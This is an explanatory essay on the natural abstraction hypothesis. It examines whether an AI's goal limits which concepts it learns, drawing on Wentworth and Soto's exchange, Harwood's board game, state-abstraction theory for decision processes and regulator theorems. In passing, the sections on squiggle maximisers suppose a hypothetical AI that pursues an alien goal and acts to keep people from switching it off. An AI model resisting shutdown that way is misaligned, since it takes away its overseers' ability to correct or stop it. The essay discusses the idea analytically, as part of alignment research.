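# Does general intelligence let an AI learn any natural abstraction at run time, whatever its goal?

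## The claim and the terms it uses

An AI system that pursues a goal needs concepts to describe the world, and its goal may influence which concepts it forms. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, disagree about how strong that influence is. If it is strong, an AI with a strange goal might use concepts that no human shares, and its designers could find its plans very hard to read or correct. Humans and AI systems could understand most of each other's concepts if the influence is weak, however different their goals.

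John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argued that an AI's goal has only a weak influence on which concepts it learns. He made the argument in a conversation that Martín Soto, another alignment researcher, published on the web forum LessWrong. *Natural Abstraction*, the forum's index of posts on the subject, dates the conversation to 12 February 2024. Wentworth claimed that general intelligence is useful for some goals, and that a generally intelligent agent keeps track of many concepts and can learn almost any natural one in its environment when it needs to. He used terms he had developed over several years.

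### Abstractions, natural and otherwise

An abstraction is a summary of part of the world that keeps some information and discards the rest. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) gives the example of a gear, which consists of a huge number of vibrating atoms. Anyone predicting what the gearbox will do needs only one number, the gear's angle of rotation.

A summary statistic is a quantity that holds all the information in some data relevant to a stated question. Suppose someone tosses a coin a hundred times to find out whether it favours heads. If the tosses do not affect one another, the number of heads holds all the information the tosses give about this, and their order adds nothing. But the number of heads is not enough to tell whether heads ever came up ten times in a row. Many of an agent's questions come from its goal, so one might expect the goal to shape its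 concepts too.

A natural abstraction is a concept that, by hypothesis, many different minds would come to use because of the structure of their environment. "Tree" is plausibly one, because trees have so much in common that someone who has studied a few can predict a good deal about the next. "Object that stood within four metres of a red door last Tuesday" is also an abstraction, but knowing that an object fits this description helps to predict almost nothing else about it, and two separate civilisations would be unlikely to arrive at it.

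The natural abstraction hypothesis is the claim that such abstractions exist and that a wide variety of minds converge on them. Wentworth divided it into three parts in 2021:

- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system itself can carry all the information that matters far away from it.
- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the abstractions that people use in everyday thought and language.
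- Convergence: a wide variety of minds learn and use approximately the same summaries.

His example is a sled on a slope. Billions of variables could conceivably affect its speed, including the phase of the moon and any curse on the hill, but an experimenter who controls perhaps a dozen of them gets the same speed every time. Wentworth considered abstractability and human-compatibility empirical claims and convergence a more mathematical one, and he wrote at the time that researchers lacked even the tools to test the hypothesis. Soto's doubts are about convergence. Two agents in the same world, with the same good summaries available, could still use different ones because they want different things.

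An agent tracks an abstraction when it keeps an up-to-date estimate of the abstraction's value, as a driver does with the fuel in the tank. It picks up an abstraction when it forms and starts using one it did not use before, as a learner driver does with the biting point of the clutch. A world model is whatever in an agent lets it predict how its environment responds to actions. For example, a cook who knows that a pan will boil sooner with the lid on has a small world model.

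An ontology is the set of concepts in which an agent describes the world. A birdwatcher's ontology contains wrens and warblers where a neighbour's contains only small brown birds. In *The Plan*, Wentworth (2023) argues that people do not get to choose the ontology, because the subject matter determines which divisions work and people have to discover them. He retells a discussion in which one participant described a manager who acts as if two teams need to agree only on office space, and so approves one team's plan for a testing device that would shake the whole building.

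### Goals and general intelligence

Arbital's *Terminal versus instrumental goals / values / preferences* explains the usual distinction between the two kinds of goal with everyday examples. People usually open a car door because they want to drive somewhere, so opening it is an instrumental goal. Someone who enjoys chocolate may want it for no further reason, in which case it is a terminal goal.

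A woman who looks after her elderly father has all three kinds of goal that matter here. She wants him to be comfortable for its own sake, so that is her final goal (Arbital's word is "terminal"). Saving money and staying on good terms with the neighbours are instrumental goals, because they help her keep him comfortable. Her proximate goal is whatever she must bring about next, such as getting the boiler working on Monday or finding out on Thursday whether his new tablets are making him dizzy. Her final goal has stayed the same for years, but she often learns the day's proximate goal only that morning.

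Goal content is what a goal is about, as opposed to how difficult or open-ended it is. Growing one edible tomato and breeding the best tomato in the country have similar content, but the second takes far more knowledge.

General intelligence, in this debate, is the ability to learn and use whatever abstractions a new task needs. Someone has it if they can learn about boiler pressure on Monday and drug interactions on Thursday. Wentworth gave a real example in the comments under an earlier essay: over a couple of years, a colleague had found housing for 13 people at two days' notice, shipped books abroad in time for Christmas, moderated online debates and built a prototype of an office.

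Run time is the period after training, when a system is acting. For a spam filter trained on old messages, run time begins when it starts sorting new mail. The claim is about learning at run time, so showing that the training data covered an abstraction is not enough to support it.

### Soto's question and Wentworth's answer

Soto first asked whether anyone had written up the idea that natural abstractions depend on one's goals, and Wentworth knew of no one who had. They applied the idea to a box of gas and agreed that abstractions depend at least on what an observer can sense. Soto then asked what this meant for Wentworth's plan for aligning AI.

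Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) sets out the plan, which assumes good interpretability tools, or tools that show what goes on inside a trained network. Researchers would look inside the AI for its own concept of whatever they want it to aim at, such as its user's intention, and for the internal search process it uses to work out how to reach its goals. They would then rewire the search to aim at that concept.

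Wentworth did not think this robust enough to try on a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. It also assumes that the AI contains a search process of this kind and that the natural abstraction hypothesis holds, and he said either assumption might fail. *The Plan*, published six weeks before his conversation with Soto, keeps the same steps and adds that researchers need a reliable translation between the network's concepts and human ones. In his 2025 update of *The Plan*, Wentworth wrote that it has changed little since and that natural abstraction is still the main subject of his research, so Soto's question still applies.

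The question was why Wentworth did not worry that the AI's concepts would depend on its goal. Training might leave an AI with a goal nobody intended, and Soto's example was a goal about "molecular squiggles". The AI Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* describes the thought experiment behind the phrase, in which a hypothetical AI values something humans would consider almost worthless, such as the number of tiny paperclip-shaped molecular structures in the universe. Soto suggested that by the time researchers look inside such an AI, some of its abstractions may have changed to suit squiggles, and the researchers may not understand them.

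His remedy was to check the AI's abstractions throughout training. If abstractions depended strongly enough on goals, this might take a trillion checks, which would make the plan unworkable, but he guessed that the dependence is weaker than that. He also raised the hopeful possibility that an AI that has learned its concepts from human-scale tasks might find an alien goal hard to form, or might pursue it so badly that further training would remove it.

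The shorter of Wentworth's two answers was that some goals create an incentive for general intelligence, which brings an incentive to track many abstractions and includes the ability to pick up "basically-any natural abstractions in the environment at run-time".

Wentworth's longer answer uses his Gooder Regulator theorem to explain where the incentive comes from. *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) presents this theorem as a repair of an older result about whether a successful controller must contain a model of what it controls. He said that, for some goals in some environments, an agent finds out only later what its proximate goals are. He compared this to a game in which the players learn the winning conditions late. They can still do useful things early on, such as collecting resources, gathering information and building general-purpose tools, because these would help under almost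 any winning condition. Alignment researchers call this instrumental convergence, the tendency of very different final goals to lead to the same instrumental goals. An agent in that position benefits from learning many natural abstractions in advance and being able to add more as it learns about its goals.

Wentworth then applied the argument to both humans and AIs. He claimed that humans have this kind of general intelligence, so he could probably understand the squiggle abstraction once he paid attention to it. He claimed that an AI that is both dangerous and highly useful would have this intelligence too. Such an AI would probably already track the most broadly relevant abstractions in its environment, and he expected these to include most general properties of humans, though not the particulars of each person.

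Soto restated the argument, and Wentworth agreed with the restatement ("Yep!"). In Soto's version, an agent directly observes only some features of the world but can use them to learn about others, just as people, who cannot see infrared, build thermal cameras to detect it. This works if a fairly simple structure, such as the laws of physics, connects the features. Agents that can do this will keep learning about more features, because more knowledge is sometimes useful. The initial differences due to their senses and goals will then fade, leaving them with quite similar sets of abstractions.

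Wentworth's short answer is mainly about what an agent can learn. By agreeing with Soto's version, he also accepted its prediction that different agents will in fact learn much the same things. Soto found this reasonable but wanted more quantitative arguments, and he thought the important question was how much convergence there is. *Abstractions are not Natural* (Alfred Harwood, 2024) covers much of the same ground from a more sceptical angle.

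### Four links

The argument has four links.

1. Some goals, in some environments, reward readiness for many different tasks.
2. An agent that is ready for many tasks already holds many abstractions.
3. Such an agent can also form new abstractions when a task calls for them.
4. The content of an agent's goal therefore limits only a little what the agent can understand.

The argument starts from an AI's incentive to be generally intelligent, but a squiggle maximiser might gain a great deal from general intelligence and still finish training without it. Wentworth fills this gap with a separate claim that any AI dangerous and useful enough to matter will be generally intelligent. That claim is plausible, but it is partly a decision about which systems to discuss.

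Having many abstractions is different from being able to form new ones, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the other. For example, a doctor who knows thousands of diseases may be slower to work out an unfamiliar illness than a doctor who knows far fewer.

The conclusion depends on the difference between a goal's content and its difficulty. An AI that has to keep one squiggle intact in a sealed dish for a second needs to know very little. An AI that has to fill a galaxy with squiggles would need to understand physics and engineering, and probably the humans who might try to stop it. Both goals are about squiggles, but the second requires broader understanding because it is harder, so an AI with an equally hard goal about something else would need much of the same knowledge.

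None of this concerns what the agent cares about. An AI could understand human comfort as well as the woman who looks after her father does, and use that understanding only to make more squiggles.

### The qualifiers

Wentworth qualified the claim in several ways that a summary can easily lose. He referred to some goals, to natural abstractions, and to an ability to learn those abstractions when needed. A system that heats a block of flats shows what happens without each qualification.

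The simplest such system is a thermostat, which compares one reading with one setting and switches the boiler on or off. Its task never changes, so it would gain nothing from knowing what a tenant or a winter is. The claim would therefore be false if it covered every goal, including the thermostat's. More elaborate systems raise the same difficulty. *A “Good Regulator Theorem” for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) points out that artificial life researchers have built many systems that perform tasks apparently without a model, although the paper itself defends a different version of the idea that good control involves a model.

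Now suppose the owner installs an AI that manages the whole building and faces a new kind of problem every week. It might well learn the abstraction "draughty flat" from a handful of complaints, because signs of draughts appear together in the heating bills, the window frames and the tenants' moods. But suppose the owner also tosses a coin for each flat and calls it "blue" if the coin lands heads. The AI can memorise the list, but however many flats it has seen, it has no better than an even chance of guessing whether the next one is blue. A claim about all abstractions would imply that the AI could learn to predict this too, which is far more than Wentworth said.

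People can disagree about which side of this line a concept falls on. A commenter on the 2025 update of *The Plan* suggested that love, humour and probably consciousness are natural concepts for humans but less natural for an AI, because they depend on how a particular mind is built. If that is right, Wentworth's claim does not cover some of the concepts people most want an AI to have.

The last qualifier distinguishes having an ability from using it constantly. If general intelligence meant tracking every natural abstraction at once, the building's AI would have to track the damp in every wall and the health of every tenant, and no system of limited size could do that. Wentworth said the world is too big for him to track every object in it. In the comments under his 2022 essay, he also wrote that most people spend most of their time acting on stored habits and rarely use their full ability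 to search for solutions.

This matters for his plan because the building's AI might have no concept of legionnaires' disease until the first tenant falls ill, and then acquire one within the hour. Researchers who looked inside it the day before would have found no such concept to point its search at.

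## How a single known goal decides which abstractions are useful

Anyone who stores gas cylinders wants to know the pressure inside them, because too much can cause a burst. Soto opened his conversation with Wentworth by suggesting that pressure is a useful abstraction only because people care about large-scale events such as a cylinder bursting. He said that someone who cared about the position of one particular particle would have no use for it. If he was right, the usefulness of even a textbook natural abstraction depends on what the observer wants.

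### A box of gas

Wentworth at first denied that the goal mattered here. Suppose an observer measures the gas now and wants to predict where the particle will be some time later. Pressure, volume and temperature contain almost all the usable information that the gas's current state gives about its later state. The particle's position is part of that later state, so the three numbers are still a summary statistic for it.

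Soto disagreed. The particles in a gas can be arranged in an enormous number of ways, and one can group these arrangements by pressure, by the chosen particle's position, or in many other ways. Soto argued that grouping by pressure and grouping by position are orthogonal, meaning that an arrangement's group under one gives no information about its group under the other. The particle is as likely to be in the left half of a high-pressure box as in the right, and the same is true of a low-pressure box, so reading the pressure gauge does not help an observer find the particle.

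Wentworth replied that observers can't really choose what they track. Their instruments determine which arrangements they can tell apart, and they can only choose which observations to ignore. Chaos makes most of the fine detail useless, because tiny measurement errors grow until they ruin the prediction. Heninger (2023) calculated that in pinball, uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits one of the table's disks, so after 12 bounces an error the size of an atom has become as large as a disk. Molecules in air collide billions of times a second, so without extraordinarily precise measurements, nobody can predict where the particle will be any better than pressure, volume and temperature allow.

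The LessWrong post *maybe insensitive functions are a natural ontology generator* extends this argument to a superintelligence. If colliding billiard balls are a good model of the gas, a superintelligence would make the same predictions as a human scientist. It would measure conserved quantities such as the total energy and assume nothing else about how the particles are arranged. Any other large-scale prediction would require knowing the starting positions to more and more decimal places as time passes.

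The chaos argument shows that the observer can't do better than pressure, volume and temperature, but it doesn't show that the observer needs all three, because a summary statistic can contain more than the question requires. The particle must be inside the box, so the volume gives some information about its position. Pressure and temperature add nothing to that if gravity is negligible. So Soto was right that pressure is useless for this goal, and Wentworth was right that no other measurement of the gas would be more useful than these three.

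Wentworth had already allowed for an extreme case of this, in which the observer wants to know only the tenth most significant binary digit of the particle's position. This is like dividing the box into 1,024 thin slices, numbered in order, and asking whether the particle will be in an odd or an even slice. No feasible measurement would predict the answer better than a coin toss, so the observer has no reason to care about any abstraction. Wentworth also limited his claim to times that are not too close together. If the interval is so short that the particle hits nothing, an observer with a good enough instrument would want its position and velocity.

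By the end, Soto had conceded that an agent can track only what it can work out from its senses, and that an agent whose goal concerns anything else is "just screwed". He added that evolved creatures should mostly have goals about things they can detect, because a mechanism for pursuing anything else would have served no purpose. Wentworth agreed with Soto that natural abstractions may depend on goals as well as senses, if a natural abstraction means a summary for one chosen variable rather than for everything the observer can detect.

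The remaining disagreement is therefore partly about definitions. In a follow-up post, *Why does generalization work?*, Soto asked whether the same physics might contain many sets of large-scale patterns, each visible only to observers who are themselves patterns of that kind. In the comments, he called his point ["at its heart, trivial"] but said it might help clear up confusion about how much world models depend on the observer.

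### A board of 36 squares

A gas is a favourable example for Wentworth, because chaos makes so little about it predictable that agents with different goals have few predictions to choose between. Harwood's *Abstractions are not Natural* describes a game with no chaos and no hidden information. The board has 6 rows of 6 squares, each black or white. The player sees the whole board and can move a cursor one square at a time or flip the colour of the square under the cursor. After a million time steps, the player receives a score and the board resets to a random pattern.

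Harwood imagined two players that are identical except for their utility functions, the rules that assign a score to each outcome. Player A gets a point for every black square in the top half and every white square in the bottom half, which have 18 squares each. Player B gets a point for every white square on the outer rim, which has 20 squares, and every black square in the inner block of 16. Both players must use short programs. Player A could use this one:

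```
repeat:
    if the square is in the top half and white, flip it
    if the square is in the bottom half and black, flip it
    move to the next square
```

Player B could use the same program with different categories:

```
repeat:
    if the square is on the rim and black, flip it
    if the square is in the inner block and white, flip it
    move to the next square
```

Each program earns the full 36 points for its own player. Counting the squares shows that each player would have little use for the other's categories.

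| | Inner block | Rim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top half | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Bottom half | 8 | 10 | 18 |
| Total | 16 | 20 | 36 |

Both halves have the same proportion of rim squares, so knowing that a square is in the top half doesn't help a player guess whether it is on the rim. The two groupings are orthogonal, like those Soto described, but here the player can see and control everything. If player B had only the categories "top half" and "bottom half", and had to paint each half a single colour, it would do best by painting both white. That would score 20 points, and player B could do it without any categories. With player B's categories, player A would score 18, the average for a random board, whichever colours it chose.

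A third player could do without these categories by using a lookup table with two instructions for each square, one for when it is white and one for when it is black. The table would have 72 entries and could get a perfect score on either goal. On a board with a million squares it would need two million entries, while the short programs would hardly change. Harwood argued that abstractions save memory, so a player with no pressure to save memory may never form them. A goal therefore decides which abstractions are useful only if the agent has some use for abstractions.

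Harwood designed the game so that its two players differ only in their goals, which isn't true of his examples from nature. Mice presumably recognise the vibrations of a cat coming up behind them, and honeybees recognise a dance that tells them there are flowers about 40 metres away. People don't form these concepts by default, because they have no use for them. A defender of natural abstractions could answer that people can learn what the bees' dance means. Harwood replied that they will do so only if they value understanding bees, and that even people who cared a great deal needed years of study. But bees also have different senses and much smaller brains than people, so the example can't show that goals alone make the difference.

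He concluded that agents will share abstractions only if they have similar goals, senses, environments and physical constraints. He argued that with so many conditions, the natural abstraction hypothesis is close to the trivial claim that identical systems form identical abstractions.

The game is a thought experiment with an unusual board. Each round starts from a random pattern, so the colour of one square gives no information about any other. The board has nothing like trees or gears for a natural abstraction to summarise, so the only reason to group the squares is the score. Harwood has shown that goals determine which categories are useful in a world without natural categories, but not that they would do so in a world full of regularities.

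A commenter under the post pointed out that if A and B played on the same board, A would have a reason to learn "rim" and "inner block" to predict what B would do. A's goal would be the same, but its environment would now contain an agent that uses those categories.

Wentworth replied in the comments that agents with different goals should still converge, and that it would be evidence against his hypothesis if they didn't. He limited this claim to agents whose goals reward fairly general capabilities and who acquire those capabilities. A narrower agent would use only some of the natural abstractions. Harwood's game rewards nothing beyond painting one fixed pattern, so by this standard it doesn't test the hypothesis.

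Alex Altair, who discussed these ideas with Harwood, suggested as a compromise that a small change in an agent's goal might change its abstractions only slightly, and that a large change in abstractions might require a vastly different goal. The game gives some support to the first claim. If player A's goal changed so that one square in the top half should be white, "top half" would still be useful, with one exception. The second claim looks doubtful, at least for this board, because player B's goal takes no longer to describe than player A's, yet none of player A's categories help with it.

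### What an agent can ignore without loss

Computer scientists have worked out more generally which differences an agent can safely ignore. They usually describe its task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. The reward represents the goal. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and the value of an action is the total reward the agent can expect after taking it, usually with later rewards counting for less.

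A state abstraction sorts states into groups, and the agent treats all the states in a group as the same. Abel's dissertation, *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), gives the example of an agent that has to reach the far end of a wide, empty hallway. The agent needs to know how far along the hallway it is, but it can ignore how far it is from the side walls. If it had to touch the left-hand wall instead, it would need to know its distance from that wall but not how far along the hallway it is.

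*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) defines five kinds of abstraction by what each preserves. The table lists them from finest to coarsest.

| What the abstraction preserves | When two states may share a group | Is the best plan for the groups also best in the full task? |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Every action brings the same immediate reward and has the same chance of leading to each group | Yes |
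| Values under every policy | Every action has the same value, whatever policy the agent follows afterwards | Yes |
| Optimal values | Every action has the same value, if the agent acts optimally afterwards | Yes |
| The best action and its value | The same action is best and has the same value | Yes |
| The best action only | The same action is best | Not always |

Li and colleagues proved that any abstraction that meets one of these conditions also meets all the conditions below it. *Understanding Behavioral Metric Learning* (2025) points out an exception for policies that react to irrelevant details. Suppose two rooms differ only in their wallpaper, and the agent's policy is to turn left when it sees stripes. The rooms could have different values under that policy, even though the wallpaper affects neither the rewards nor where each action leads.

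Walsh, Li and Littman's *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* uses an example to show how much each kind of abstraction can discard. An agent moves around a grid and can also change a colour and a counter. The penalty for changing the colour is larger when the colour's number is high, while the penalty for changing the counter is always the same. An agent that needs the optimal value of every action must keep track of its two coordinates and the colour, because the colour affects the penalty for a pointless colour change. If it needs only the best action and that action's value, the coordinates are enough. To preserve just the best action, it needs only one coordinate, but planning with this abstraction can produce a worse policy.

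*State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables* (Jong and Stone, 2005) gives a small example of how that can happen. An agent chooses between two actions. The first gives no immediate reward but leads to a state where the agent can get a reward of 3. The second gives an immediate reward of 1 and leads to a state where the agent can get at most 1 more. The same action is best in both of the later states, so the coarsest abstraction merges them. The agent then can't tell that one is worth more than the other, so it takes the immediate reward and finishes with 2 instead of 3.

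All five kinds depend on the reward. The last four do because values and best actions depend on what the agent is trying to get. The first kind does because its definition requires merged states to bring equal rewards, even though a model of the world sounds like something any agent could use, whatever its goal. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) includes the same requirement in its definition of bisimulation, the standard name for this kind of equivalence.

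Dropping the requirement would not produce a useful abstraction that suits every goal. The remaining condition is only that merged states have the same chances of leading to each group. Putting every state into one group satisfies it, because every action then leads to that group with certainty. So the way the world changes doesn't determine which differences matter. Soto raised a similar objection in the comments under his conversation with Wentworth. He wrote that if a grouping counts as natural because it helps to control certain other groupings, then one must already care about those other groupings.

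An agent could instead try to predict everything it can observe. Its abstractions would then depend on its senses and not on its goal, which is close to the definition of natural abstraction for which Wentworth's argument works best. The theory allows this, but an agent with one fixed goal may have no reason to make the extra effort.

### One fixed goal, and other cases

An agent with a single, known goal can safely ignore anything that doesn't affect how well it achieves that goal. Two such agents with different goals can share a world and have the same senses, yet have no useful categories in common. Wentworth's claim doesn't cover such agents, just as it doesn't cover a thermostat.

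Some engineers build systems to take advantage of this. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) presents a method that learns an abstraction for a single reward and discards information that doesn't affect it. This lets a fairly small model cope with distracting images. The paper acknowledges that the discarded information may be essential for another task, so the system must learn a new abstraction when the reward changes. The paper contrasts this method with DreamerV4, which learns from unlabelled video without targeting a particular task and needs a much larger model and more data.

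But an agent that could safely ignore something will not necessarily do so. Keeping every distinction also preserves the best policy, so we cannot predict from the theory what a trained system will contain. Even an agent that has always known its goal may need a lot of experience to find out what it can ignore. Jong and Stone tested their method on a simulated taxi that has to collect a passenger and drive to one of four places. The passenger's destination does not affect the taxi's best move until the passenger is on board. To discover this from experience, they trained the taxi on the full task 25 times, with about 75,000 steps each time.

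An ambitious squiggle maximiser would need to understand people even though its goal is fixed, because the value of an action includes its distant consequences. If people could switch it off, two situations that differed only in what those people intended would have different values, so it could not merge them without loss. The taxi and the players on Harwood's board need only a few categories because their tasks are small as well as fixed.

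The result also doesn't apply to an agent with several possible tasks. Walsh and colleagues designed an algorithm that uses a sample of tasks to choose an abstraction for new ones. It keeps a variable if even one task in the sample needs it. An agent that might have to play Harwood's game for either goal would need both pairs of categories.

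## Why an agent that learns its goals late must prepare for many

Unlike the players on Harwood's board, who know from the start which pattern will score, the players in Wentworth's game learn the winning conditions late, so they can't tell at first which facts will matter. If the winner turns out to be whoever can name the card that an opponent discarded in the second round, a player who ignored the discards because they looked useless will lose.

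This is the first step in Wentworth's argument, that preparation helps an agent achieve some goals. An agent can be in this position even if it has always known its ultimate goal.

### Fixed goals with unknown steps

A mountain rescue team has one final goal, to get people home alive, but it learns its proximate goals when someone calls. One night it has to find a lost child, and the next it has to carry a man with a broken ankle across a river. The team can't tailor its preparation to a call it hasn't received, so it prepares for the range of calls that might come. It learns the paths, records which streams flood, and practises with ropes it may not need for years.

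An ambitious squiggle maximiser would be in a similar position. It would always want squiggles, but next month it might need to refine a metal, repair a factory or outbid a rival for electricity. Even very fine details can become relevant. In Soto's example, a person's survival might turn out to depend on the position of one electron, and an agent that cared about the person would then start to care about the electron.

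A final goal still limits the range of tasks, so the rescue team will probably never have to translate a sonnet. But instrumental convergence makes the ranges for different final goals overlap. A squiggle maximiser and an AI that wanted to eradicate malaria would both need to get money, electricity and working computers, and to keep people from switching them off. Information that helps with those tasks is useful to both.

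A commenter under Wentworth's 2021 essay on regulators proposed a theorem along these lines about power, meaning the ability to achieve many different goals. To judge how much power an action would give it, an agent has to estimate how well it could then pursue each of those goals, so it needs to know about whatever affects any of them. Wentworth expected such a theorem to hold, but neither gave a proof.

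Money buys help with almost any task, so an agent can collect it without knowing what the tasks will be. Facts are less interchangeable. For example, knowing which streams flood doesn't help in an avalanche. An agent with limited storage has to choose which facts to keep. Wentworth's Gooder Regulator theorem describes the best choice under certain conditions.

### What Conant and Ashby proved

Wentworth's theorem grew out of an older one. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) argued that anything controlling a complex system well has to model it. They hoped this would give brain science a theoretical basis. If they were right, a brain that is efficient at keeping its owner alive must learn by forming models of its environment.

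Their setting has a system in some state S, a regulator that takes an action R, and an outcome Z that depends on both. In one of their examples, a hunter shoots at a pheasant. S covers the movements of the bird and the gun, R is what happens in the hunter's brain, and Z is where the shot goes.

Conant and Ashby counted a regulator as successful if it made the entropy of the outcome as low as possible. Entropy measures how unpredictable something is. An outcome that never varies has zero entropy, and a fair coin toss has 1 bit.

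Suppose a greenhouse is equally likely to face a cold night or a mild one. Without heating, it stays at 15°C on a mild night but falls to 5°C on a cold one. A heater, used only on cold nights, can keep it at 15°C. If the heater comes on at random on half of the cold nights, the greenhouse is at 15°C three nights in four, and the entropy of its temperature is about 0.81 bits. If the heater comes on every cold night, the temperature is always 15°C, so the entropy is zero.

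Conant and Ashby proved a general version of this. If a regulator sometimes responds to the same state with actions that lead to different outcomes, it can lower the entropy of the outcomes by favouring whichever is already more common. So a regulator that makes this entropy as low as possible always produces the same outcome from the same state. It might still choose at random between actions that have the same result, but Conant and Ashby considered that unnecessarily complex. The simplest optimal regulator always responds to the same state with the same action, which makes R a function of S.

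They called a regulator of this kind a model of the system. Wentworth objected in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that the proof shows far less than the word "model" implies. The proof assumes that the regulator sees the whole state of the system, so it has nothing to work out. A regulator could copy its input to its output and still count as a model. One that does the same thing in every state would also count, because a constant is a function of S.

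The word "every" in the title is also wrong. Conant and Ashby acknowledged that some optimal regulators are not models, but dismissed them as unnecessarily complex. "Good" is misleading too, since a faulty heater that holds the greenhouse at exactly 60°C all year keeps the entropy of the temperature at zero but kills the plants.

Virgo and colleagues proved a theorem that does cover every successful regulator, but it uses a much weaker idea of a model. They start with an agent that can keep its situation within an acceptable set indefinitely. An observer can then interpret each internal state of the agent as a belief about which states the environment might be in, and these beliefs change consistently as the agent receives new information. The beliefs depend partly on the observer, so another observer might attribute different ones to the same agent.

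Even a doorstop passes this test. It has only one internal state, so an observer can credit it with one unchanging belief, that the environment is in a state from which the door will stay open. Virgo and colleagues accept that such a model is trivial. They also reject Conant and Ashby's conclusion that designers of regulators should always begin by building a model. A theorem that applies to doorstops can't show that successful agents know much about the world, so Wentworth's argument needs stronger conditions than success.

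### Incomplete information

Wentworth first repaired the theorem for a regulator that sees only some data X and has to infer the system's state from it. He also replaced the goal of low entropy with high expected utility, the average score the regulator can expect. The regulator's choice now depends on the posterior, the probability of each possible state given the data. Suppose two patients have different symptoms that point to the same illnesses with the same probabilities. A doctor who only wants to cure them has no reason to treat them differently.

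Wentworth proved that the simplest of the best regulators depends on the data only through the posterior. He wasn't sure whether this was also true when the goal is to minimize entropy, because the best response to one observation may depend on the responses to others. For example, a thermostat might hold a room at exactly 18°C on some days and 22°C on others. The temperature is perfectly predictable on each kind of day but still varies over the year.

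Harwood proved in *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) that the result does hold for entropy. If a regulator divides its responses between two actions with different effects, its results are a mixture of those from always choosing one and those from always choosing the other. The mixture has higher entropy than the average of the two, so at least one of the consistent policies must have lower entropy than the mixture. The same reasoning applies to a regulator that responds differently to two observations with the same posterior. The proof also covers actions whose effects are partly random.

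Harwood emphasised that these results concern behaviour, not internal structure. A regulator may act exactly as if it had calculated the posterior without having done so, just as a child who has memorised the multiplication table gives the same answers as one who works out each product. Harwood also pointed out in the comments that the theorems describe the best behaviour, not how a regulator might learn it.

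### The Gooder Regulator theorem

Wentworth's main result concerns what an agent stores when its information comes in two batches and it can carry only a limited amount from the first to the second. Similarly, in a hospital handover, a doctor examines a patient in the evening and writes a note. In the morning, a colleague learns what decision is needed and has only the note to work from.

| Symbol | Role in the theorem | Hospital example |
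|---|---|---|
| S | The state of the system | The patient's condition |
| X | The early data | Everything the evening doctor observes |
| M | The stored model | The handover note |
| Y | The later data, which selects the task | The decision needed in the morning |
| R | The action | The treatment the morning doctor chooses |
| Z | The outcome | What happens to the patient |

The theorem has four main conditions:

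- The agent makes the best possible decisions, in the sense of maximising expected utility.
- Information arrives in at least two batches, and the agent has to keep what it needs from the early batch until it acts.
- Storage is costly, so the agent keeps as little information as it can without making its decisions any worse.
- The possible tasks are varied enough. Whenever two early observations give different posteriors, at least one possible task has a different best action for each.

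Wentworth also assumed, to keep the proof simple, that only one overall policy is best. Under these conditions, the note treats two early observations as the same exactly when they give the same posterior:

M(x₁) = M(x₂) if and only if P(S | x₁) = P(S | x₂)

The proof considers what the morning doctor has to calculate. Suppose for simplicity that the later data reveal only the task. The expected utility of an action r, after early data x and with task y, is

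Σₛ P(s | x) × u(r, s, y)

where u is the utility of the outcome and the sum runs over every possible state s. The early data appear in this formula only through the posterior, P(s | x). If two examinations give the same posterior, the best treatment is the same for every task, and a note that distinguished between them would waste space.

Now suppose that two examinations give different posteriors but the evening doctor writes the same note for both. By the condition about varied tasks, a decision might come up in the morning for which the best treatment differs between the two cases. The morning doctor would have the same note and the same decision in both cases, so would choose the same treatment and be wrong in at least one. The evening doctor therefore has to write different notes when the posteriors differ.

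The note therefore includes everything the examination revealed about the patient's condition and leaves out unrelated details, such as the colour of the curtains. Even if a slightly raised temperature doesn't affect whether the patient can go home, the evening doctor has to include it, because the question in the morning might be whether to operate.

The utility function appears in the proof but not in the conclusion. A poisoner who took over the morning shift would need the same note as the doctor, as long as the decisions he might face were also varied enough. The theorem's strongest support for Wentworth's claim is that two agents with opposite goals would keep the same information about a system if they observed the same data and prepared for sufficiently varied tasks. An agent's goals can still affect whether its tasks are varied enough.

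The theorem applies to the agent's internals only because Wentworth assumed that the agent has an internal store. It doesn't show that every successful agent has one or specify how the agent encodes the information. The evening doctor could write in Latin or use a single code number for each possible posterior. A posterior also isn't a list of concepts, so a researcher who found such a note inside an AI would know that it contained the relevant information but might not find a separate part that meant "fever".

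The early data must also be unavailable later. If the morning doctor could repeat the examination quickly and easily, the note could be blank. An agent that can look information up has more reason to preserve its ability to do so than to remember the information. The theorem covers only storing information before the task is known, whereas general intelligence, as Wentworth uses the term, also includes learning new abstractions afterwards.

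### One square and a short note

A small example, using Harwood's board but a new task, shows how much an agent has to store as its uncertainty about the goal grows. The agent sees the position of one square, with all 36 positions equally likely. It writes a label on a note and forgets the position. It then learns which pattern is the goal and has to name, from the note, the colour the square should be. The position is both the early data and the state of the system, and the pattern is the later data.

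If the agent knows from the start that the pattern will be goal A, with a black top half and a white bottom half, it needs only two labels, "top" and "bottom". Each covers 18 squares.

Now suppose the pattern might instead be goal B, with a white rim and a black inner block. The agent needs four labels:

| Label | Squares | Colour under goal A | Colour under goal B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top rim | 10 | Black | White |
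| Top inner | 8 | Black | Black |
| Bottom rim | 10 | White | White |
| Bottom inner | 8 | White | Black |

No two rows have the same pair of colours, so merging any two labels would cause mistakes under at least one goal. Within each row, the agent can still forget which square it saw.

If the pattern could be any of the 2³⁶ (about 69 billion) ways of colouring the board, the agent needs a separate label for every square, because for any two squares, some pattern makes one black and the other white. Its best note is then a complete record of the position, with no squares grouped into categories.

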